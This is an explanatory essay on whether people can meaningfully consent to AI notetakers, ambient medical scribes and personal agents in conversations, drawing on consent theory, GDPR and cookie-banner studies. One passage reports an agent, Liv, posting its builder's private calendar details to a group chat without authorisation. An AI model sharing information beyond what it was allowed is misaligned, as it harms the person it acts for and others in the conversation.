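# Can people meaningfully consent to AI in everyday conversations?

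## What would it mean to consent to an AI in a conversation?

AI systems now take part in many everyday conversations between people. They write the minutes of video meetings, draft notes on medical visits, answer the phone for businesses and post messages in group chats. AI participation means that an AI system records, transcribes, analyses or speaks in an exchange between people, or stands in for one of them. Usually one person or company chooses the AI, and everybody else finds it there. A non-user is someone whose words or image the AI takes in because someone else chose to use it.

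People usually try to make using AI in a conversation acceptable by asking permission. A host says "do you mind if I record this?", an app shows a button, or a clinic hands over a form. Per-use consent means asking again every time someone switches the AI on. Whether asking protects anybody depends on what consent is supposed to do and what it takes to give it, which philosophers and privacy lawyers have long argued about.

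### Where people meet these systems

The most familiar form of AI in a conversation is the notetaker that joins a meeting as an extra participant. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an ambitious version for Zoom: the agent appears in the participant list under its own name, has a video tile that displays its state, follows the talk and the shared document, and can speak. Its designers announce the agent and treat joining the meeting after that as consent.

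Other notetakers never appear in the meeting. Granola runs on one participant's computer and picks up the sound there. Its home page, *The AI notepad for back-to-back meetings*, promises "Notes, actions and memory. Without a meeting bot." The other people on the call may not know it is running. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), Thorin Klosowski, a privacy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described how little they can do: "You hope the other person would tell you that they're doing that."

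The equivalent in a doctor's office is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. For example, a patient describes a pain in her knee while a phone on the desk picks up both voices, and a few minutes later the doctor corrects the draft and signs it. The patient chose the doctor but probably not the software, and she may be saying things she would never say in a meeting.

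A personal agent acts for one person, often with access to their calendar and email. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built one in early 2026, named it Liv, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes what happened next.

AI can answer phone calls or make them. A restaurant can use a voice agent to answer its phone, so someone who calls to book a table talks to software. An AI agent, Liv, once called a restaurant for Borges, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, and booked the table in three minutes. Commercial agents followed in September 2026, when Meta's Muse and a rival, Instinct, added phone calling. In *#38*, an issue of his newsletter on voice AI, the journalist Mehta (2026) describes calling a friend through one of these assistants and finding that it did too little to explain why an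 agent was calling.

Smart glasses bring these issues into face-to-face conversation. They put a camera, microphones and an AI assistant in ordinary-looking frames, so a wearer who asks about the scene in front of them may also be transmitting the face and voice of anyone in it. Mehta had a similar worry about a notetaking ring he tested, because its light was so faint that people nearby could mistake the ring for jewellery or a fitness tracker.

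More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half of its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it every day and that the most common use is shopping, so the total isn't a count of agents taking part in conversations. But Muse also sends emails and makes calls, and the total leaves out the people who receive them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises a "secure, private personal AI agent", which is a promise to the account holder.

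### What consent changes

Consent changes what other people are allowed to do. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the philosopher and lawyer Heidi Hurd (1996) writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". The physical events may be identical, but the person on the receiving end has said yes. Hurd distinguishes consenting, which creates rights for others, from promising, which creates obligations for ourselves. A colleague who agrees to a notetaker gives the host a right that the host did not have before.

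This is also why invalid consent can be worse than not asking. If the colleague didn't understand what she agreed to, or had no way to refuse, the host leaves believing they have permission that she didn't really give.

Hurd holds that consent requires a particular state of mind, and that even this is not enough, because the state of mind may come from youth, insanity or duress. Other theorists she cites, such as the philosopher Joan McGregor, treat consent as something a person does, a kind of performance. Neither view easily supports the *Jarvis* rule that joining the meeting counts as agreeing. On Hurd's view, someone who clicks "join" while thinking about the agenda has not consented to the agent at all. On McGregor's view, she has at least done something, but it is unclear whether clicking "join" means yes to an AI or just yes to the meeting.

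Accounts of consent also differ on what valid consent does. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight possible accounts. In six of them, consent removes an obligation that the other person had. In the other two, it only stops the consenting person from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. Suppose a company trains a model on a meeting transcript, and a participant finds that a clause she accepted allowed it. If her acceptance removed the company's obligation, she has no grievance, but if it only prevents her from complaining, the company may still have wronged her. The second description seems to better fit many people's unease about terms they technically agreed to.

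### When a yes counts

The law professor Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), defines consent as meaningful when the person is informed, has not been coerced or unduly manipulated, and is capable of weighing the costs and benefits. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A patient can know that software is listening, feel no pressure, and still be unable to judge what a recording of her voice could be worth to somebody in five years.

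Legal systems require less than this, to varying degrees. The common American approach is notice and choice, in which an organisation posts a privacy notice and treats people who carry on without objecting as having agreed. This is an opt-out arrangement, where the practice goes ahead by default unless the person objects. An opt-in arrangement requires the person's agreement first. The US uses both. Companies may send marketing emails until the recipient unsubscribes, but websites need a parent's agreement before they collect a young child's data.

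Either can be rigged with a dark pattern, which is an interface that steers people towards a choice that serves the company rather than them. For example, a bright "accept" button might appear next to a grey "more options" link, while the option to refuse is two screens further on.

The European Union uses an opt-in model of consent. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains what each of these conditions means, and they are stricter than most people who click "accept" would guess.

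Consent is *freely given* only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) conclude that employees can rarely consent freely to anything their employer asks, because they fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office and the employer gives anyone who prefers not to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere for the duration. A workplace AI notetaker would need a comparable alternative for a colleague who refuses, perhaps a meeting with handwritten minutes and no resentment.

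*Specific* consent means a separate yes for each purpose. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) rejects "improving user experience" as too vague. Someone who agrees to an AI taking minutes has therefore not agreed to the conversation being used for model training.

*Informed* means that the person knows beforehand who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for, and that she can change her mind.

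*Unambiguous* consent requires a clear affirmative act, so silence, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down a page don't qualify. Joining a call is an act, but people join calls to talk to each other, so joining is hard to read as a clear yes to anything else. Health data and data that identifies people by their bodies also require an express statement, such as a signature or a spoken yes, and this requirement matters for the ambient scribe.

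Withdrawing must also be as easy as agreeing, and once a person withdraws, the organisation has to stop the processing it justified by consent.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for handling personal data under the GDPR, and an organisation that can rely on another doesn't need to ask for consent. The EDPB thinks employers should mostly rely on other grounds because their staff can't freely refuse. So the strict conditions for consent apply only to organisations that choose to rely on it, and don't guarantee that an organisation will ask for it.

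Solove thinks opt-out and opt-in consent both fail. Failing to opt out doesn't show that someone agrees, and even people who actively opt in can't foresee what algorithms will do with their data, while the requests keep multiplying. He writes that the conditions for meaningful consent exist mainly "in a fairy tale". Yet he doesn't want to abolish consent. Some people gladly trade their data for a discount or want an app to track their location, and a state that made all these decisions for them would take away a freedom they care about. He calls this the consent dilemma, and it applies to AI in conversations too, since many people are happy to have a machine take notes.

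### Agreeing to the guest, agreeing to the recording

Conversations add a complication that websites don't, because "Is it all right if the AI joins us?" can refer to the AI's presence in the conversation or to the processing of what people say. Processing includes storing, analysing or sharing their words afterwards, or training a model on them. A person can welcome the AI's presence without knowing about the processing.

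Borges and Gill make this distinction their main practical conclusion, and their best evidence for it is a baby photograph. Liv, an AI agent, went live on 8 February 2026 and over two months took part in nine group chats, seven on WhatsApp and two on Signal, with some fifteen to twenty people. In one group Borges asked each member by name. Elsewhere he added the agent without asking, and someone replied "who da fuck is Liv?"

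In a Portuguese-speaking group he did ask, and the members agreed. Later one of them posted a picture of her son. The agent didn't react, and she was hurt enough to ask it (in translation), "Liv, why didn't you react to the photo of my son?"

She could see a rude guest, but not that the photo had passed through a system running on Borges's server. The system's memory lasts from one conversation to the next, and only Borges controls it. Nobody had explained this to her. She did consent to Liv's presence, but that consent did not cover what happened to the photo, and the boy had not agreed to anything.

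Most people know AI from private chats, where whatever the system remembers belongs to the person talking to it. Some group products are built to match that expectation. Borges and Gill point out that when OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group chats, it kept personal memory out of them and created no new memories from them. So two friends who agree to "an AI in the chat" could get a system that keeps nothing for later or one that may keep everything.

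Liv also leaked information about Borges himself. When a friend suggested a Friday lunch, Liv posted that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. He had built the agent and agreed to have it in the chat, but he hadn't authorised it to share that.

The study is Borges's own report on Liv, an agent he built and lived with. He coded the data alone and sells a subscription product built on the same design. His co-author, Asif Gill, is at the University of Technology Sydney, but the observations are Borges's. The twelve "interviews" were online forms that his friends filled in, and the study doesn't include people who turned the agent down. This is weak evidence of how people in general feel about an AI in the chat. But Borges is about the best witness available on what the system could store, and the distinction between presence and processing depends on little else.

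The study ran into the same gap. Borges first asked his friends to take part in a survey, then realised that this didn't cover analysing their messages, and went back to ask again. All thirteen people concerned agreed, and the mother approved the passages about her after reading them in her own language. So the gap can be closed, but in this case it took a second round of individual requests to people who all knew Borges.

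A small survey suggests that many people care about what happens to a recording after it is made. For *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated minutes in automotive engineering, researchers asked people whether they would let them record meetings if they deleted the recording after processing and used it for nothing else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 answers averaged 1.59, with a median of 1. When asked for reasons against recording, twelve people named personal or confidential information, four named deliberate misuse outside the original context, and only four expressed a general discomfort with being recorded. Because the question promised deletion and no other use, the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a notetaker offered without that promise.

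Some designs let people decide when an AI speaks but not whether it listens, which matters more. *Jarvis* has a mode in which the agent raises its hand and the group decides whether to let it speak, and presents this as consent to each intervention. This is considerate, but the agent must already be listening to know when to raise its hand, and the group doesn't get to vote on that.

### A test

Legal validity and moral magic are both about whether the person asking has done enough. For the person being asked, a more practical question is whether the asking does her any good. Consent protects someone only if that person:

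1. notices the request;
2. understands it, including what will happen to the words afterwards;
3. can refuse without serious cost;
4. has the refusal honoured.

A failure at any one point is enough to undermine consent. People may never be asked about a notetaker they can't see. The mother in the group chat noticed the request and agreed, but did not understand it. An employee may understand but not want to be the one who tells her manager to turn the notetaker off. A guest who objects and sees the notetaker leave the call can't tell whether another is running on someone's laptop.

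## What do people do when software asks them to agree?

Companies have asked people to agree to licences, privacy policies and cookie banners for decades, and researchers have recorded how people respond. Hardly any of these requests concern a conversation, but studies of them test all four conditions for protective consent on thousands of people at a time. AI notetakers are too new to have a comparable record.

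### Almost nobody opens the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sell software online. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract a buyer accepts before using the program, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

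Bakos and colleagues were testing the "informed minority" hypothesis, which economists and courts use to argue against regulating standard-form contracts. A seller offers everyone the same contract and can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones. Suppose 10% of shoppers read the terms and would walk away from a nasty clause. The clause then costs the seller 10% of its sales, which is probably more than it earns, so the seller leaves it out and the careful minority protects everybody else. With one or two readers per 1,000, the clause costs at most 0.2% of sales, and almost any clause is worth including. The researchers conclude that the argument is doubtful in a market where both theorists and courts had relied on it. Shoppers could open rival licences with a few clicks, so the obstacle was reading and understanding them.

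Displaying a software licence more prominently produced hardly any more readers in Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, which used similar records of shoppers' clicks. The people who did read the licence were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Law*, describe how the software company PC Pitstop hid an offer in its licence of a reward for customers who read that far and got in touch, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

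The informed-minority argument also assumes that the people who read the terms are customers. A non-user in a meeting who reads the notetaker's terms and dislikes them has no subscription to cancel, so the vendor loses nothing unless she persuades the host to cancel his.

### Unread terms still stop people complaining

People who skip the terms still treat them as meaningful afterwards. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) gave participants a story based on a real American case. William buys a car, and the salesperson offers him a payment plan with no fees. He signs the contract without reading it and discovers its $2.99 fee for every payment only when the charges start.

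American law generally lets the victim of a fraud like this escape the contract. But 84% of the 57 ordinary participants expected a court to make William pay, and 62% said he had consented to the fee, although only 32% thought it fair to charge him. In a comparison group of students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools, only 51% expected William to lose and 38% said he had consented.

In a second experiment, 100 people read a similar story and wrote down what they would do in the customer's place. The salesperson lied in both versions, but the unread contract included the fee in only one. When the contract included the fee, 73% said they would just pay, compared with 15% when it didn't. Only 10% thought of legal action when the fee was included, compared with 57% when it wasn't, although a court might well not enforce such a clause.

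The participants were small online samples imagining a situation, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suspect that people overstate how readily they would complain. But that bias probably inflates the answers in both versions, so it probably doesn't explain the 58-point gap between them. Telling participants about the laws against deceptive selling helped, though many still felt that the contract's terms were final.

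Hurd's question about whether consent removes an obligation or merely silences a complaint also has a psychological side. A participant who learns that her meeting went into a training dataset may look up the terms she clicked through and blame herself. If she does, the vendor benefits from her consent whether or not it was valid.

### A week of cookie banners

Nearly everyone clicks "I agree" on a licence, so there is little variation to study. Cookie banners are more revealing because they often let people say no. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep items in a shopping basket from one page to the next, while tracking cookies let advertising companies recognise the same browser on many sites. EU law requires websites to get agreement before they use cookies they don't strictly need, and they ask for it with a banner.

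Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran an unusually realistic experiment on these banners. The main sample was 563 American adults recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each installed a browser extension that showed the researchers' own banner on websites, whether or not the site had one. If the site did have a consent form, the extension replaced it and tried to enter the participant's choice in the original, so clicking "reject" had real consequences.

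Each time a participant reached a new site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. The neutral one showed "cookie settings", "accept all" and "reject all" together, with none emphasised. Another moved "reject all" off the main screen, so people had to open the settings to find it, and a third did the same with "accept all". Two designs showed all three buttons, one with "accept" at the top and the other with "reject" at the top. The sixth put "accept" at the top in a bright colour and greyed out the others. Every banner had an X in the corner to close it.

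Participants in the experiment first visited 20 assigned sites, from YouTube and the *New York Times* to a little-known weather page. Then they browsed as usual for a week, while the banner kept appearing on sites that were new to the extension, at most once every 10 minutes for some people and once an hour for others.

With the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned visits and on 61% of visits during the ordinary week. In the table of results for the ordinary week, the first row shows shares of visits, and the other rows show changes from the first in percentage points.

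| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close with the X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden in settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden in settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" at the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Reject" at the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" at the top and coloured, others grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

In Farronato and colleagues' study, moving "reject all" off the main screen cut rejections from 24% to about 6% of assigned visits, a drop of roughly three quarters. On ordinary visits during the week, rejections fell from 14% to about 5%, a drop of roughly two thirds. The paper's introduction understates these effects by giving them as 17.8% and 9.4%, which the tables show are percentage points. Changing the colour or order of the buttons never shifted any answer by more than about 4 points.

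During the week, most of the drop in refusals didn't turn into acceptances. In an appendix, Farronato and colleagues separate the effect of hiding "reject" from that of putting "accept" on top. Hiding "reject" raised the share of people who closed the banner by 6 percentage points. It raised the share who accepted by 1.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Closing a banner may feel like refusing, and 52.2% of participants believed that it was. Only 21.7% believed that it meant accepting, which is how American websites usually treat it. So someone who wants to refuse, can't see how, and clicks the X has usually agreed. (The passage that sets out the paper's economic model swaps these two shares, but the introduction and the survey results agree on the version given here.)

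When a consent banner hid "accept all" in its settings, acceptance fell from 61% of visits to about 18%, mostly because people closed the banner. Opening the settings took about four extra seconds, and most people who would otherwise have accepted didn't bother.

During the week, participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the neutral banner. They each visited about 53 different sites, so at the average American wage of $36 an hour, a banner on every site would cost each person about $4 of time a week.

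The experiment found no sign of consent fatigue, the decline in attention to requests as they multiply. People who saw the banner on 53% of the sites they visited made much the same choices as people who saw it on 30%. Farronato and colleagues point out that this difference may be too small to reveal fatigue. The share of banners that participants closed rose by nearly 2 percentage points a day over the week, but they may have been losing interest in the study.

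### Why the best banner defaults to acceptance

Farronato and colleagues estimate that, among systems that ask on every site, people would be best off with one that shows all the buttons clearly and treats closing the banner as a yes.

The estimate comes from a model of how people choose. Rejecting has a value of 0 by definition, and accepting has a value θ that varies from person to person. If an option is hidden, the bother of opening the settings reduces its value by C. Closing the banner has a value of pθ plus a term for how tempting the X button is, where p is the probability the person assigns to closing being treated as acceptance. People choose an option of value u with probability e^u divided by the sum of e^u over all the options, so they usually, but not always, pick the option they value most.

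Fitting this model to the clicks produces three groups. "Acceptors" make up 45% of people, and the value they place on accepting (θ) is 2.66. "Discerners", at 37%, also lean towards accepting (1.21) but are more willing to customise. "Rejectors", at 18%, strongly dislike tracking (−4.96). C is between 1.7 and 2.9, which is higher than θ for both groups that favour accepting.

Farronato and colleagues convert these values into dollars based on what people's time is worth. Spending four extra seconds on each of 53 sites costs someone who earns $42 an hour about $2.50 a week, and this sets the scale for the other values. When people act on a false belief, such as thinking that the X means no, the model scores the actual outcome. Only the differences between rows in the table are meaningful.

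| Rule, in dollars per person per week | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects (the EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
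| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

In the model, defaulting to acceptance leaves people better off on average because most would rather accept than reject, and many of them close the banner without choosing. When the default switches from no to yes, acceptors gain 26 cents a week and discerners gain 35 cents. Rejectors lose $1.03, but there are fewer of them, so the average gain is 7 cents.

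A seven-cent difference is a weak basis for policy. By the same calculation, the ranking would reverse if rejectors made up about 23% of the population instead of 18%. The sample presumably underrepresents people who detest tracking, since everyone in it had accepted $7.50 to install an extension that recorded their browsing. Websites in the EU couldn't adopt the top-ranked design because silence can't count as consent there.

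The advantage of choosing once for the whole browser is much more robust, at $3.70 a week over the best banner. Asking on every site would match it only if each banner took less than 0.64 seconds. Among participants, 62.4% said they would prefer a tool that answers banners for them, and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

All of this assumes that a click on "accept" is evidence of what someone wants. Ginger Zhe Jin (2026), an economist at the University of Maryland, questioned that when she discussed the paper at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in February 2026. She asked whether 61 to 65% was too high given how worried people say they are about privacy, and whether people accept because they fear the site will work badly if they refuse. The paper's survey gives her some support. Of those who accepted, 21.9% said it was just easier and 17.6% wanted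 the site to function properly. The most common reason, given by 38.6%, was trust in the website. That is a better reason to accept, but it doesn't show that people trust the advertising companies behind the site.

Jin also doubted that competition would fix the banners. People never see what happens to their data after they choose, and they may not know that a design has steered them. As in the informed-minority problem, they don't know enough to avoid the sites responsible.

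Farronato and colleagues also leave out how one person's choice affects other people, a limitation that matters more for conversations than for cookies. Economists who study data markets worry about these effects because what one person shares helps a company make inferences about others.

### How much of a yes is habit?

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found that hiding the option to refuse made no difference to whether people agreed. The researchers told 228 participants that the task was to rate the design of eight news websites, which were invented for the experiment. Each site opened with a consent request that used some combination of three dark patterns, or none: a preselected "agree", a brightly coloured "agree", and a refusal reachable only through "manage options". The requests mentioned no benefit of agreeing.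 Most people agreed to every request, whatever its design. When asked afterwards how much they had thought about the decision, they gave an average of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Graßl and colleagues then reversed the tricks for 255 people, so that the design favoured refusing. Preselecting the refusal or hiding "agree" did make people more likely to refuse.

In both experiments, hiding "accept" led fewer people to accept, and colour had little effect. The results differ on hiding "reject", which may be partly because so few of Graßl and colleagues' participants refused to begin with that the number could hardly fall. Their participants also saw each imaginary site for only three seconds and had been told to think about how it looked, whereas Farronato and colleagues observed people on sites they used every day.

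Researchers disagree more deeply about what a yes means. Farronato and colleagues read it as a preference. Graßl and colleagues found that people agreed even when given no reason to, and concluded that they were acting on reflex. The browser experiment partly supports both views. People were less willing to accept on adult, political and government sites, and 7 points more willing on sites they normally visited, so they were paying some attention. But only about 18% of visits ended in acceptance when "accept" was one click further away, and only about 5% ended in refusal when "reject" was. Very roughly, then, people had a preference firm enough to survive one extra click on a quarter of visits, and on the rest their answer depended on which button was easiest to reach.

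In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) distrust experiments like these in general. They argue that years of banners with no real choice have taught people to click "accept", and that participants may share more than usual because they expect researchers to look after their data. Both effects would inflate the acceptance rate.

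Figures from outside the laboratory look different. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 Advance Metrics analysis of how visitors handled real banners, though they advise caution with it. In that analysis, 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted, 5.3% rejected and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. They also cite a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 33% said they customise their choices. In the browser experiment, 3% of choices on the neutral banner were customised, so people evidently customise less often than they remember.

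Plain language makes consent banners easier to read, but it can't supply missing information. Bećirović and colleagues rewrote banner texts from 200 websites, lowering the reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a 12-year-old. But many of the originals left out what the data was for or were vague about it. Some people may not even find the banner. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) found that a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people, announced only 39% of cookie notices as soon as the page loaded.

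Regulators have pushed websites to put "reject" next to "accept", and many now do. Grossman and colleagues judged 45% of the relevant sites in their sample fully compliant with European rules on banner design. Of those compliant banners, 38% still used size, colour or placement to draw the eye to "accept". Judging by the browser experiment, this emphasis matters much less than the hidden "reject" buttons it replaced.

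### Refusals that websites ignore

A website may keep tracking someone even after she finds and clicks the reject button on its banner. A widely repeated figure is that 65.4% of sites do this.

The figure comes from Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. They built a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, and sent it to 97,000 sites popular in the EU and UK, using a list from March 2023. The crawler looked for a cookie notice, clicked the option to refuse if there was one, browsed a few pages and collected the cookies the site had set. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to identify which cookies were for analytics or advertising.

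Bouhoula and colleagues say that 65.4% of the sites that offered a refusal "likely" collect data after users refuse. People tend to leave out that the figure covers only sites offering a refusal, and the paper's own list of findings also gives it as 65.4% of websites. The picture is worse across all sites, because 56.7% of the notices had no option to refuse. Together, the two figures suggest that only about 15% of notices offered a refusal that worked. More popular sites were more likely to have a reject button and also more likely to ignore refusals.

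In a more recent crawl, from May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted requests to known trackers. Sites with a cookie notice made an average of 43.4 of these requests before the crawler chose an option, 218.5 after it accepted, and 44.5 after it refused. Of the 602 sites where the crawler managed to refuse, 62% made more requests after it refused than before it chose.

The 62% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a single extra request is enough to include a site, and the averages barely differ. Accepting multiplies the tracking by five, so refusing clearly helps, but it doesn't eliminate tracking because much of it starts before anyone has answered.

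Consent is also required to be as easy to withdraw as to give. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) scanned 14,000 websites and found that sites frequently obstruct people who try to withdraw it. The obstructive sites set 25% more cookies on average. Other sites charge people for refusing. One German site asked visitors to pay €4 to opt out, and those who didn't pay could be profiled by 207 other companies.

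Some of these failures come from how online advertising works. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a site still sends data to advertising companies when a visitor opts out, but attaches a note about the opt-out and trusts them to discard the data. According to *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), if someone accepts a tracker's cookie on one website and later refuses it on a second site that uses the same tracker, her browser may still send the old cookie.

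### Apple's tracking prompt

One consent request has clearly changed what happens to people's data. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, an app could read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device, unless the owner had found the setting to turn it off.

Farronato and colleagues quote a figure from AppsFlyer, a company that measures mobile advertising, which put opt-in rates at around 44% as of 2024. In the browser experiment, 61 to 65% of people accepted tracking on a neutral banner, and in two laboratory studies that Farronato and colleagues cite, 77% and 83% did.

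The difference has several possible causes. Apple's prompt puts the option to refuse above the option to allow, but the browser experiment suggests that the order has an effect of only about 2 points. Its wording also nudges people, in this case towards privacy. Farronato and colleagues also suspect that people guard phone data such as location more closely than their web browsing.

Who controls the prompt probably matters more than any of these. Apple writes it, so an app can't hide the option to refuse two screens down. Apple also controls the identifier, so the app doesn't get it when someone says no. A website with a consent banner both designs the prompt and enforces the choice, and it profits when refusals are hard to make or ignored.

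Even with Apple's prompt, a refusal doesn't block every form of tracking. Jin notes that after the prompt arrived, companies turned to other methods, including fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its particular combination of settings.

### From a banner to a conversation

The findings about reading probably carry over almost unchanged to AI notetakers. Someone who joins a video call and sees a notice linking to the notetaker's terms is in the same position as the software shopper, but in more of a hurry. There is no obvious reason she would open the terms more often.

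The findings about hidden refusal options should also carry over, and with more force. Under the *Jarvis* rule, joining the meeting counts as consent, so the only way to refuse the agent is to leave, which is like a consent banner with no reject button. If a four-second detour is enough to prevent two thirds of refusals, having to miss the meeting will prevent nearly all of them, and the participant list will make agreement look unanimous.

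Silence is harder to interpret in a conversation than on a website. Suppose a host says "I've got the notetaker on, by the way" and a colleague carries on talking. The host may take this as a yes, while the colleague may think nobody has asked her anything yet. On websites, people disagreed about what an X in the corner of a banner meant, even though it had a fixed technical meaning.

The case for accepting website tracking by default doesn't apply to AI in meetings. It depended on small stakes, on a majority who wanted to accept, and on each person's choice affecting only their own data. A website can track one visitor and not the next, but a microphone on a table picks up the whole room. When the host agrees, the AI captures everyone's words, and honouring one person's refusal may mean switching it off for people who wanted it.

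Refusing a cookie is also private, whereas refusing an AI notetaker happens in front of the person who brought it, who may be a boss, a doctor or a friend. Worry about offending that person could make refusals rarer. But a person who asks can explain, and a patient about to describe her symptoms may pay more attention than someone trying to read a recipe. People were warier of cookies on adult, political and government sites, so they seem to adjust when the subject is sensitive. Cookie research can't settle which effect is stronger, because people responding to a banner aren't answering another person.

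Checking whether refusals are respected will also be harder. Researchers sent crawlers to thousands of websites and found sites that ignored refusals, but they can't use a crawler to check a colleague's laptop. Apple's prompt works because Apple controls the app's access to the data. If someone objects to a bot that joins a call as a participant, the video platform could likewise keep it out. The platform has no such control over a program like Granola, which picks up sound on one participant's own computer, and in a face-to-face conversation no platform controls what the microphone picks up.

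## What happens when people are asked before an AI listens?

Many doctors ask patients for consent in person, rather than through a banner, before they switch on an ambient scribe. Researchers have studied how patients answer and what they think afterwards. Scribes are already common. Medical Economics (2026) cites a survey of 598 British GPs (family doctors) in which 40% used a scribe, in an average of 60% of their consultations.

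### From the microphone to the draft note

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's clinics who used a scribe on an ordinary phone. The clinician opened the patient's record in an app, confirmed that everyone in the room agreed to an audio recording, and started recording. When the clinician stopped the recording at the end of the visit, the software sorted the conversation into the parts of a medical note, such as the patient's account of the problem, the examination and the plan. The clinician usually received a draft to correct within a minute.

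Time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. Clinicians rated on a seven-point scale whether paperwork distracted them while they talked to patients, and their average fell from 5.67 before the trial to 2.27 after it. So patients also benefit, because their doctor isn't typing.

The software varies in what it keeps besides the note. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, does not keep the audio, according to its *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. But a doctor interviewed for Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues' *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) had learned that the product team would store the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the product. A patient who hears "is it OK if I record this?" can't tell which of these she is agreeing to.

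Clinicians usually ask out loud at the start of the visit. Lawrence and colleagues found that this was the most common method in hospitals' public documents, followed by written forms. The companies that make the scribes mostly leave consent to the hospital. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial differed in how and when they informed patients, and many were unsure about the consent requirements.

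### Fewer than one refusal in 200

Patients at Kaiser Permanente seem hardly ever to refuse an AI scribe. Lawrence and colleagues put the refusal rate below 0.5%, citing a 2025 evaluation by Aaron Tierney and colleagues in *NEJM Catalyst*. According to Kaiser Permanente, 7,260 of its doctors in Northern California used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. If the rate refers to those visits, patients refused at most about 12,900 times.

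But those are visits in which the doctor used the scribe, and a visit in which the patient refused would not normally be one of them, so someone must have recorded refusals separately. Neither Kaiser Permanente's summary nor Feldheim (2025), in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine*, gives the number of refusals or explains how they were counted. Lawrence and colleagues also call the 2.5 million visits "users", although a patient who sees her doctor six times and never objects is counted six times.

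It is also unclear what the patients were responding to. Lawrence and colleagues mention standard notification "such as signage or verbal explanation". Kaiser Permanente's summary describes patients being "informed", while its quality assurance page describes clinicians seeking approval before they record. The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes a one-page handout, posters and consent before use. These accounts may all be true, but someone who walks past a poster and says nothing has neither agreed nor refused.

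Refusals can also go uncounted when nobody records why a scribe wasn't used. In a 2025 American pilot, clinicians used an AI scribe in 66.7% of 8,100 visits, with individual clinicians ranging from 30% to 89%. According to *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, neither the institution nor the vendor recorded why clinicians didn't use it in the other visits, so the refusal rate could have been 1% or 20%.

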